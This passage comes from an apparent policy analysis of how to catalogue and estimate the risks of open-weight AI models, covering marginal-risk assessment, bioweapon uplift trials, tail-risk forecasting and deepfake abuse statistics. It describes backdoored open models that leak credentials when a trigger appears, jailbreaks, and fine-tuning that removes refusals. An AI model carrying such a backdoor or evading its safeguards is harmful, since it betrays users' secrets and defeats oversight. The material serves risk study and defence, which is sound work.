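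1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different resources and will use different methods.
2. Describe the existing risk. Establish how much of this harm would occur if open models did not exist.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abusive images.
4. Present evidence of marginal risk. Show what open models add, given those risks and defences. If the comparison is with a closed model, check how well its safeguards really work.
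5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. New defences may appear, and open models may help to build them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how quickly criminals will adopt them.

The fourth step depends on the two before it. An open model that explains some biology adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia, and a large volume of fraudulent emails adds little if filters already catch them.

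Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse on their list. Six of the seven identified the threat clearly, but the studies did much worse on the later steps. The studies of phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence of marginal risk, and those of voice-cloning scams and intimate imagery offered only some. Four studies did not examine their assumptions. The biosecurity study described its attacker well, covered existing defences briefly, and did not complete the other four steps.

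Only a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material by Thiel and colleagues completed all six steps. The researchers found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined, so the existing risk was low. But most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion models, whose weights are public, and users had disabled the watermarks. The researchers also explained that if the volume grew, moderators and police would have to search through increasingly lifelike fakes to find children who were really being abused. Their work showed that there can be good evidence of marginal risk even while a harm is still small.

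Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study may be sound but cannot by itself show that open models increase risk. They chose only one study for each kind of misuse and did not require it to compare open models with closed ones. Several co-authors worked for organisations with an interest in open release, but the team published a reason for every mark, so readers can check each one.

#### A candidate risk

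One danger not among the seven is that a criminal could publish a tampered copy of a popular open-weight model. The copy would behave normally until a certain trigger appeared, then leak its user's passwords.

Help Net Security reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor, so an attacker wouldn't need a laboratory or a large budget. When they ran the model in a programming tool, the trigger made it give away the project's credentials.

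The risk already exists in other forms. Attackers have long hidden malicious code in ordinary software, and they have also hidden it in model files, because one common file format can run code when loaded. Hosting sites scan the files, although researchers at F5 Labs, a security research group, warn that a scan doesn't guarantee safety. A developer can also sign a file cryptographically so that users can confirm their copy matches the original.

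The evidence of marginal risk is mixed. Anyone can offer an altered copy of an open-weight model, but not of a hosted one, which customers get from the company that runs it. However, the evidence that the attack works comes from experiments rather than attacks on real victims. Besides ProjectDiscovery's experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe ran one in which they planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

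Signatures should make the attack considerably harder with little extra effort. But they only prove who published a file, so they don't help if the publisher planted the backdoor. They are also less useful to people who want a version modified by a stranger, and enabling such versions is much of the reason for publishing weights. Testing is a weak substitute, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably see a model that behaves well.

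The case depends on at least two checkable assumptions: that many people download models from publishers they know nothing about, and that they give those models access to passwords. If either is false, the danger is much smaller.

It would be a mistake for the keeper to reject this candidate at the fourth step for lack of evidence of real harm. The mechanism is clear, it depends on open weights, and there are things to measure, such as the share of downloads that go to unsigned copies and the number of backdoored models that researchers find on hosting sites.

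#### Harms without evidence

Critics can object that such a test excludes any harm nobody has yet gathered evidence for. It may even keep these harms out permanently, because governments use lists of recognised risks to decide what research to pay for, and a harm missing from the list may never receive the study that would get it admitted. Researchers also have less to gain from studying a harm that no agency has asked about.

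The best reply is to admit such harms but mark them as unproven. Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework to analyse risks, and it does not require a catalogue's keeper to discard a candidate that fails a step. If evidence is missing at the fourth step, the keeper can note what research is needed. Kapoor and colleagues also want governments to fund research on the risks of open models and to protect it from developers' interests. Under this approach, the biosecurity study would be enough to put its subject on the list, with a note of the four questions still unanswered.

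Listing risks as "unproven" has drawbacks. Every entry takes up somebody's time, and a list that admitted every conceivable harm would be no more useful than no list. Journalists and politicians may also ignore the label and treat the entry as an official finding of danger. To limit both problems, each candidate should come with a plausible mechanism by which open weights could make the harm worse, and with at least one thing that can be measured. An unproven entry should justify gathering evidence but not restricting models. For a weapon that could kill thousands, tests showing that a model can really help to make it should be enough to remove the label, without waiting for the first victims.

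The framework needs one more adjustment to handle social harms, because Kapoor and colleagues wrote it for intentional misuse. Biased lending, for example, has no attacker to identify, so the first step would instead describe a bank, the model it uses and the customers it turns away. The remaining steps still work. The existing risk is the discrimination that borrowers already face, and the existing defences include civil rights law, which NTIA says applies equally to companies that use open and closed models. The marginal risk is whatever open weights add to that discrimination.

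### Which models the list covers

A catalogue also needs a rule about which models its keeper must watch. NTIA used a floor of 10 billion parameters. Such a floor is useful because anyone can count a model's parameters before its release, two people will get the same count, and developers of small models know they are exempt.

A model's size is an unreliable guide to what it can do. After President Biden signed the order, Meta released Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and so falls below the threshold. NTIA points out that it outperforms Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, although the older model is almost nine times as large and clearly above the threshold. Better designs and training methods let developers do more with fewer parameters, so a fixed threshold unintentionally exempts increasingly capable models every year.

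Size is even less informative when the models do different things. The floor excluded every open image generator available when NTIA wrote its report, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. Many of these generators run on an ordinary laptop or phone. Some biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins or DNA, have only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA thought any sufficiently capable tool of this kind deserved attention, whatever its size.

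Derivatives create another gap. Pruning removes some of a model's parameters to make it smaller and cheaper to run. If a developer releases a model with 12 billion parameters and a user prunes it to 9 billion, the smaller copy falls outside the rule, even if it is almost as capable. It may also be less safe. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compression can weaken a model's protections while leaving its performance intact.

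Counting the computing power that went into training has the same weakness, since developers also learn to do more with less computation. NTIA would use such numbers only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. It lists ten factors for officials to consider. Besides parameters and computing power, they are:

- the training data, including its quality and how hard it would be to reproduce
- the model's design and training methods
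- the range of tasks it can perform
- specific uses that could cause harm
- how many people and organisations use it or feel its effects
- its ability to do things it was not explicitly trained to do
- its measured performance on particular tasks
- the kinds of information it can process, such as text, images or genetic data

NTIA does not rank these factors because their importance varies with the situation. That is sensible, but it leaves developers with ten factors to consider and no way to know whether a model is covered.

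Tse and colleagues use capability instead of size to decide which models their framework covers. It applies only to open-weight models that approach or match the best existing models in areas relevant to risk. They kept the scope narrow to avoid burdening everyone else who publishes weights. The framework would cover Llama 3 8B's successors if they became capable enough. But it can miss harms that don't require a frontier model, such as a fake image of a classmate made with a generator that is several years old.

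Each risk case should set its own rule for which models it covers, because no single rule will suit every entry. The imagery case could cover any model that produces realistic pictures of people and that anyone can fine-tune, whatever its size. The weapons case could cover models that reach a certain score on tests of biological or chemical knowledge, with training computation as a quick first filter to decide which models to test. The developer of a small image generator would then have to consider the imagery case but not the weapons case.

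## Estimating rare, severe harms

Nobody is known to have started an epidemic with an AI model's help, but a count of zero is consistent with almost any small probability. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% if the true risk were 0.3% a year, and 99.7% if it were 0.03%. A decade without one is therefore almost no help in choosing between the two risk figures, although one is ten times the other.

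Analysts estimate rare, severe harms indirectly, by reasoning from things that are easier to estimate. They break a scenario into steps, ask experts, test whether beginners do better with a model than without one, or run the model on many prompts and look for failures.

### Multiplying along an event tree

An event tree divides a scenario into steps that must all succeed. The analyst estimates the chance that each step succeeds if the earlier ones have, then multiplies these chances together. Combining the result with the number of attempts per year gives an annual probability.

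In an invented example, five people a year seriously try to build a certain weapon. For each of them, the chances are:

- 20% of getting the materials
- 5% of making a working weapon, given the materials
- 50% of using it before the police intervene, given a working weapon
- 20% of killing a large number of people, given that they use it

The product is 1 in 1,000 for each attempt, so five attempts a year give an annual risk of about 0.5%. If a new open-weight model raises the chance of making the weapon from 5% to 15%, the annual risk rises to 1.5%. The marginal risk of releasing the model is the difference, one percentage point a year.

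An error in any step changes the result by the same factor. If 40% of these people can actually get the materials, every figure doubles, including the marginal risk, even though the model doesn't affect who can get them. If all four chances are twice as high as the analyst estimated, the original 0.5% should have been 8%. If they are all half as high, it should have been 0.03%. Independent errors partly cancel, and four errors of a factor of two typically combine to a factor of about four. But an analyst who overrates beginners at one step will probably overrate them at the others too.

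An analyst can also easily multiply the wrong numbers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten out of 100 people who try have laboratory training. Eight of those ten get the materials, and so do 12 of the other 90. Half of the trained people have the skill to make the weapon, and none of the others do. Multiplying the 20% who get the materials by the 5% who have the skill gives 1%. But four of the 100 succeed, because half of the eight trained people with materials have the skill. The analyst should have multiplied the 20% who get the materials by the success rate among those people, which is also 20%, to get 4%.

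Righetti (2025) applied this method in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. In his scenario, one person or a very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. His model has six parameters: the number of people at each level of education, the share who could make the virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the likelihood that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die. He drew the values from past cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a survey of forecasters.

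He then asked what would change if AI became a good coach in the laboratory and in planning an attack. AI would count as a good laboratory coach if a randomised trial found that it enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. The table shows his 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
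| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths in a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The top of the range without such AI, 1.4%, is higher than the central estimate with it. So Righetti is less sure of the present risk than of whether AI would raise it. The sevenfold rise is probably more reliable than either percentage, because some of the uncertain parameters are the same in both estimates. If he has misjudged how often an attack grows into an epidemic, both risks are wrong by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. But the ratio alone isn't enough for an official who has to weigh the risk against a model's benefits.

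Intent is the hardest parameter to check. Righetti estimates that about 0.03 per million capable science graduates would try in a given year, and he doubles that rate when AI can coach them, presumably because more people would attempt an easier task. His figures for the world without such AI imply roughly one attempt a century that gets as far as a release, which is too rare to confirm from crime records.

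Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed the report and supplied their own values. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's. Because they were reviewing his work, his numbers may have influenced theirs. Righetti points out that experts have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents even with similar models. He also published his model as a web page where readers can substitute their own numbers, so critics can at least show exactly which step they dispute.

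### Asking experts

In expert elicitation, people who know the field use their judgement to estimate probabilities without writing out a tree, though they may reason through one mentally. The organisers usually summarise the estimates by the median.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for biological risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%. Participants then answered again, assuming AI had reached certain capabilities. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. It was 1.25% if AI instead enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza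 virus.

With two safeguards in place, the 1.25% fell back to 0.4%. Major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders, and developers of frontier models would have to keep the weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). A catalogue for open-weight models therefore can't use the 0.4%, because that estimate depends on the weights of the best models staying closed. DNA screening also accounts for some of the drop from 1.25% to 0.4%, so the drop doesn't measure the marginal risk of open weights.

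Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taking the conditional forecast literally would have meant raising the estimate to 1.5% that month.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a second survey, which the institute ran after the o3 result. The median forecast for 2028 among 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists was again 0.3%, although the earlier forecasters had expected such a result to change their estimate. The comparison is loose because the groups were different and the question now included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps the later group doubted that a written test is good evidence of what an attacker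 could do. People may also be poor at predicting how news will change their minds. Either way, whoever keeps a catalogue should ask the experts again when a condition comes true, rather than switch to the number they gave in advance.

A median also doesn't show how far apart the answers are. In the second survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Some of this spread could come from the question, which counted accidental laboratory leaks as well as attacks, so forecasters who agreed about the risk from terrorists might still have disagreed about the risk of leaks.

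Different kinds of forecaster have disagreed before. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports a tournament in which participants estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put the chance of such an event at 0.25% by 2030 and 4% by 2100. The median domain expert put it at 1.22% by 2030 and 10.25% by 2100. Participants gave these estimates after discussing the question with each other.

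Since nobody can settle such a dispute by waiting for the event, researchers can ask the same people about something related that will have an answer soon and see who gets it right. The second survey did this with a laboratory trial.

### Testing beginners in a laboratory

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that claims about AI and biological risk needed closer scientific scrutiny, because both the theories of how models add to the risk and the tests of those theories were uncertain. Uplift trials address part of this uncertainty directly. Researchers give some people a model, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups' success rates. The difference can replace a guess in an event tree.

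Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked without instruction for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

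Four people with models finished (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with models cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. The interval is wide because only nine people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

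Multiplying 6.6% by 2.62, the upper end of that interval, gives about 17%, a rise of nearly 11 percentage points. Righetti's threshold is ten, so the trial does not quite rule out that mid-2025 models had reached it. The comparison is rough because the participants were mostly still students, they made a different virus, and the calculation treats the 6.6% as exact. Righetti was also a senior author of the trial and an author of the 2025 survey, so the three works are less independent than they look.

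The smaller findings suggest that the models helped somewhat. In cell culture, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that models helped by a factor of about 1.4 on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, but the researchers added this analysis afterwards to make up for the low completion rates.

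| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters in the second survey had expected more, as the table shows. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. There were only 17 of them, so the difference from the other forecasters could be chance. But they may well have overlooked how often beginners kill the cells, because someone who has run cell cultures for 20 years can forget that.

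Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. Parry and colleagues see this convergence as growing consensus, but the respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, and people can converge on a wrong number.

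#### What a null result leaves open

A trial's results apply to the models its participants used, and some of the obstacles those participants faced seem temporary. For example, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, but Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer such errors. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading about it.

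The contrast with computer-based work supports the same conclusion. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models can enable people with limited training to perform at or above expert level on biology tasks that need no laboratory. The models could supply the knowledge, and the difficulty lay in applying it in the laboratory. A model that corrects the user's technique over live video might remove much of that difficulty, and a null result from 2025 is no evidence about how well such a model would work.

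The results from the group without models will stay useful for longer, because they show what beginners can do with the internet alone, which depends much less on progress in AI. A later team could compare its own results with the 6.6%, but it would still need a control group because its participants and tasks would differ.

The trial ran its models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. This is realistic for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can run it that way. But the trial was too mild a test because no participant fine-tuned a model on laboratory protocols or connected it to automated equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

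The trial is most useful to a catalogue if it is repeated. Forecasters told Parry and colleagues that if a later trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, they would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. They expected only 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one. A 25% result is close to what a threshold should be, because it would surprise the forecasters and they have already said how they would interpret it.

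### What clean test results can rule out

A laboratory trial takes months, but a tester can send a model thousands of prompts in an afternoon. If none of them produces a harmful output, the tester can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If each prompt has a chance *p* of producing a harmful output, the chance that *n* prompts produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on *p* at the usual 95% confidence level. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/*n* when *p* is small.

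After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If users sent ten million similar queries, that rate would produce 30,000 harmful outputs. To lower the limit to one expected failure in ten million queries, the tester would need 30 million clean trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that real queries resemble the test queries. These assumptions may be fair for accidents, such as a chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous medical advice to people who meant no harm. They fail for deliberate misuse. An attacker picks each prompt on purpose and learns from each refusal to write a better one, so each attempt depends on the last. Even an attacker who learns nothing can keep trying. If 0.3% of attempts produce a harmful answer, 1,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Once someone posts a prompt that works, thousands of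 others can copy it, so failures cluster.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how repeated sampling and rewording affect the chance of a harmful answer. They put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. Rewording had an even larger effect. For one question about spreading hostility to foreigners, the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

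Open weights weaken the bound further, because it applies only to the model the tester ran. Thousands of refusals from the original are no evidence about a copy that someone has fine-tuned to stop refusing, and Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can at most make such tampering laborious. The risk from weapons therefore depends on what the model can do once its safeguards are gone, which worst-case evaluation is meant to measure before release. Tests that find no harm are more useful for entries about accidents with unmodified copies.

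A failure rate means little without a description of the prompts behind it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from an explicit mathematical recipe so that others can reproduce the distribution. They found that the same model's failure rate varied substantially with the recipe. They call their figures controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. The figures are good for comparing two models, and a catalogue could record them for that purpose.

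Eshra and colleagues find rare events without most of the brute-force sampling. They take a batch of prompts, keep the fraction with the most extreme responses, generate new prompts close to those, and repeat. If each round keeps one prompt in ten, the sixth round reaches behaviour with a probability of about one in a million. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. So far they have used it only on endless and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but hardly count as severe harms.

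Realistic prompts also improve estimates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method, tested on OpenAI's models, that replays real conversations through a new model before launch. The method predicted misbehaviour after launch much better than the standard evaluations did. Developers of open-weight models can't collect conversations from their users' private machines, but a public collection of chats gave weaker but still informative predictions. This approach also loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough, as Eshra and colleagues point out.

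### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Even when no prompt causes a failure, testers can learn from how close some prompts came compared with others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to forecast what will happen with far more queries than anyone could test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

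One method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour on a single try. Researchers estimate this for perhaps 1,000 queries, keep the ten highest values, and fit a line to them on a scale where extreme values tend to fall in a straight line. Extending the line gives the probability to expect for the worst query in 10,000 or 100,000. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, then −log *Q*(*n*) is proportional to a negative power of *n*.

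The success rate of the worst query can rise quickly as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst query in 100 works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches about −2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and −1.8 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would work about once in 60 tries, although no query in the original test came near that rate.

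Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across a wider set of conditions, their forecasts for the single worst query were that close 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a simpler statistical method did worse. The simpler method also underestimated the risk from the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Underestimating is the more serious error because it gives developers false reassurance.

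Like the 3/*n* rule, the method is weak against attackers, because Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to ten million would go beyond what they checked. To save computing, they mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, although many others would have been just as useful to a criminal.

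Angell and colleagues address the last problem. They adjust the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample harmful answers from it, and discount each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a sample. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. Open weights are an advantage here because the method requires access to them, so any outside researcher can use it.

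They then used 30% of their reworded questions to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But they divided the rewordings at random, so both groups will have contained versions of the same questions. The test therefore confirms that the method works for a larger number of queries, but doesn't show how well it works for new kinds of query.

### Equal expected losses, different worst cases

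Multiplying an entry's probability by its death toll gives an expected loss, which can be used to rank entries. In one invented entry, a flaw in medical chatbots kills about ten people every year. In another, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million. Both have an expected loss of about ten deaths a year, so this ranking would place them equally.

There is a good case for giving rare, severe harms the same weight as common, smaller ones when their expected deaths are equal. A death in an attack is no worse than a death from bad advice, and a government that faces many such risks over many years will save the most lives if it goes by expected deaths. Giving extra weight to worst cases also rewards people for imagining bigger catastrophes, since they can move an entry up the list by assuming a death toll ten times larger.

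Still, the two entries differ in ways that the expected loss doesn't measure. Doctors report the ten annual deaths, developers fix the flaw in the next version, and officials can see whether the number falls. The attack would give them no earlier cases to learn from, and if it depends on published weights, nobody can withdraw them afterwards. A million deaths at once would also overwhelm hospitals, causing further deaths that the entry may not include.

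Uncertainty about the probability also matters. Suppose the experts' best guess is 1 in 100,000, but they consider 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million equally likely. The average of the three is about 1 in 27,000, which makes the expected loss 37 deaths a year. The high estimate raises the average far more than the low one reduces it. The chatbot deaths need no similar correction, because people can count them.

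So two entries with equal expected losses can call for different responses. The chatbot entry warrants money for a fix now. For the attack entry, officials should be readier to delay a release and should spend more on measurement, since a better estimate could change what they should do. Righetti's figures show why an entry should record both numbers. With AI coaching, he expects an average of 14,000 deaths a year, but in about 99 years out of 100 there would be no epidemic and no deaths. His central estimate for an epidemic that did take off is 2.5 million deaths. An official who sees only the 14,000 could easily mistake this for a steady problem like road accidents.

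### The charge of false precision

Critics say that these calculations make guesses look like measurements. "0.15% a year" sounds like a laboratory result, and people tend to leave out the range, from 0.02% to 1.4%, as soon as they start quoting it. Righetti acknowledges a long dispute over whether numerical risk assessment suits terrorism. Terrorists adapt to defences, unlike the valves and pumps that engineers developed these methods for, and there are few attacks to learn from. He cites specialists who recommend a partly numerical approach, with simple models, a written account of the threat, and estimates from a representative range of experts.

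The usual reply is that officials make an estimate anyway when they decide, but don't disclose it. Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million a death. Suppose an agency rejects a measure that would cost $50 million a year and halve the chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. If it values lives as he does, it has acted as though that chance were below about 1 in 200,000 a year. Officials might hesitate to sign off on that figure if they had to write it down. Righetti's own estimate of the chance without AI coaching is 300 times higher.

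The reply proves less than its supporters think, because the agency may have rejected the measure for reasons that imply no view about the probability. It may have doubted that the measure would work, or the law may not have allowed it. A bad estimate can also do more harm than none if people stop questioning it. An official who reads "0.15%" may stop investigating a risk that they might otherwise have kept investigating because they knew they had no answer.

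An entry doesn't have to contain a single figure to two digits, which is where the objection is strongest. It can start with a range, such as "between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 70 a year", so that readers don't assume more precision than the estimate has. It can list the value for each step, who supplied it and when. It can also tie the threshold to a measurable input, such as the success rate in the next uplift trial, and give the final probability only as background. Officials would then have to act on a trial result that both sides can check, even if the two sides never agree on the chance of an epidemic.

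## Describing and measuring social harms

Rare harms are hard to estimate because almost nobody has suffered them yet. Many social harms already have victims, but they are hard to measure because the model is only one of the causes. For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong election date does little damage if every voter has an official card with the right date.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, therefore propose measuring such harms at three layers. The team worked at Google DeepMind and used false information as its example. For a chatbot that answers questions about voting, the layers and an indicator for each could be:

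- Capability, or what the model does by itself. The indicator is the share of voting questions it answers wrongly.
- Human interaction, or what happens when people use it. The indicator is the share of users who believe a wrong answer.
- Systemic impact, or what happens across society. The indicator is the number of people who turn up to vote on the wrong day.

Suppose a chatbot answers 10% of questions about voting wrongly, but its answers sound unsure, so only one user in ten believes a wrong answer. It misleads 1% of the people who ask. A second chatbot answers only 2% wrongly, but people trust it and eight in ten believe its mistakes, so it misleads 1.6%. Testing the models without users would make the second one look less harmful. Misled people may still get to vote if correct information reaches them another way, such as through a reminder from the election office.

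Most testing stops at capability. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023, and few of these studied people using a system or effects on society. Three quarters covered text, four evaluations covered audio, and none covered video. The survey is now old, but the reason for the focus on capability remains: a capability test may take an afternoon, while some effects on users appear only after months. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among the people who label training data, still uses the three layers and repeats the warning that capability tests alone are not sufficient evidence of real-world harm.

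Open weights make the two outer layers harder to study, because a developer can't run experiments with users it doesn't know. Tse and colleagues point out that the same weights may end up in healthcare, finance or an unregulated hobby project, and that the risk can differ greatly between these settings even though the model's abilities are the same. They conclude that developers should set the triggers for action before release more conservatively for open models than for closed ones.

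Systemic effects may be impossible to observe until people have adopted a system. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts or studying comparable technologies in the meantime. For an open-weight model, the closest comparison is usually the previous open-weight model.

### A risk case on sexual images

The data on fake sexual images are better than the data on most social harms, so these images are a good test of whether NTIA's format works for harms other than those from weapons.

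In the scenario, someone with a home computer and no training in machine learning downloads an open-weight image model. He fine-tunes it on photographs of a woman he knows, or downloads a model someone else has already tuned, and makes sexual images of her without her consent. He then sends them to her friends or threatens to. In the child scenario, the images show a real or invented child. The adult and child scenarios differ in law and in what could count as a legitimate use, so they need separate thresholds, but they share most of their indicators.

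NTIA's weapons template covers how much expertise a person needs and how easily they can get the materials. For deepfakes of particular people, both indicators are already at their easiest level, so they can give no further warning and others are needed. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that people were tuning image models to a particular person with as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a consumer machine. Many people have posted that many photographs online.

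#### Counting the derivatives

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 tuned derivatives with the tag "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Almost all of them produced realistic pictures of a real person, and people had downloaded the tagged files about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. The researchers also looked more closely at two families of open models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 derivatives that depicted real people, 96% depicted women.

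The count is an imperfect measure of sexual abuse. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders who intended that use had a reason to hide it. About 14.5% of the derivatives were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". Some people who downloaded the files probably only wanted to make a joke. But one download can be used to make any number of images, and the researchers could not see what people share in private groups. The count shows how easily someone can get a tool for making sexual images of real people, but it is a poor guide to the number of victims.

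#### Counting the images

One long-running count of harm to children comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation that finds and assesses child sexual abuse material online. IWF (2026) reports that its analysts found more AI images of abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, including images of children under two. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 images in those six months, compared with just over 4,500 in the whole of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about 2.8 times as high.

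Those figures cover still images only, and a year earlier such figures would have missed a sharp rise in videos. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) counts 3,440 videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. About 65% of the 2025 videos were in the most severe legal category. If the two reports use the same definitions, still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, so counting only still images would have suggested that the problem was shrinking.

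The count also depends on how well analysts can recognise AI images. They used to look for an overly polished finish, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says this sign was no longer reliable in 2025. As models improve, analysts may mistake more AI images for photographs, and the count could fall while the problem gets worse.

Children can report fake sexual images of themselves whether or not analysts have found them. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives figures from Report Remove, a service that helps children keep intimate images of themselves off the internet. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The totals include images that someone may have altered with ordinary editing software.

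#### Thresholds and responses

The table sets out how a risk case could use these measures. The thresholds are invented.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Threshold | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: how often strangers recognise an adult volunteer in a model's pictures, after testers tune it on 20 photographs | To be measured | Half the pictures, if the model can also produce nudity | Developer filters the training data or delays release |
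| Use: share of a model's popular derivatives that depict real people | 7% for Stable Diffusion, 29% for Flux | 10% within six months of release | Hosting sites remove the files and ban repeat uploaders |
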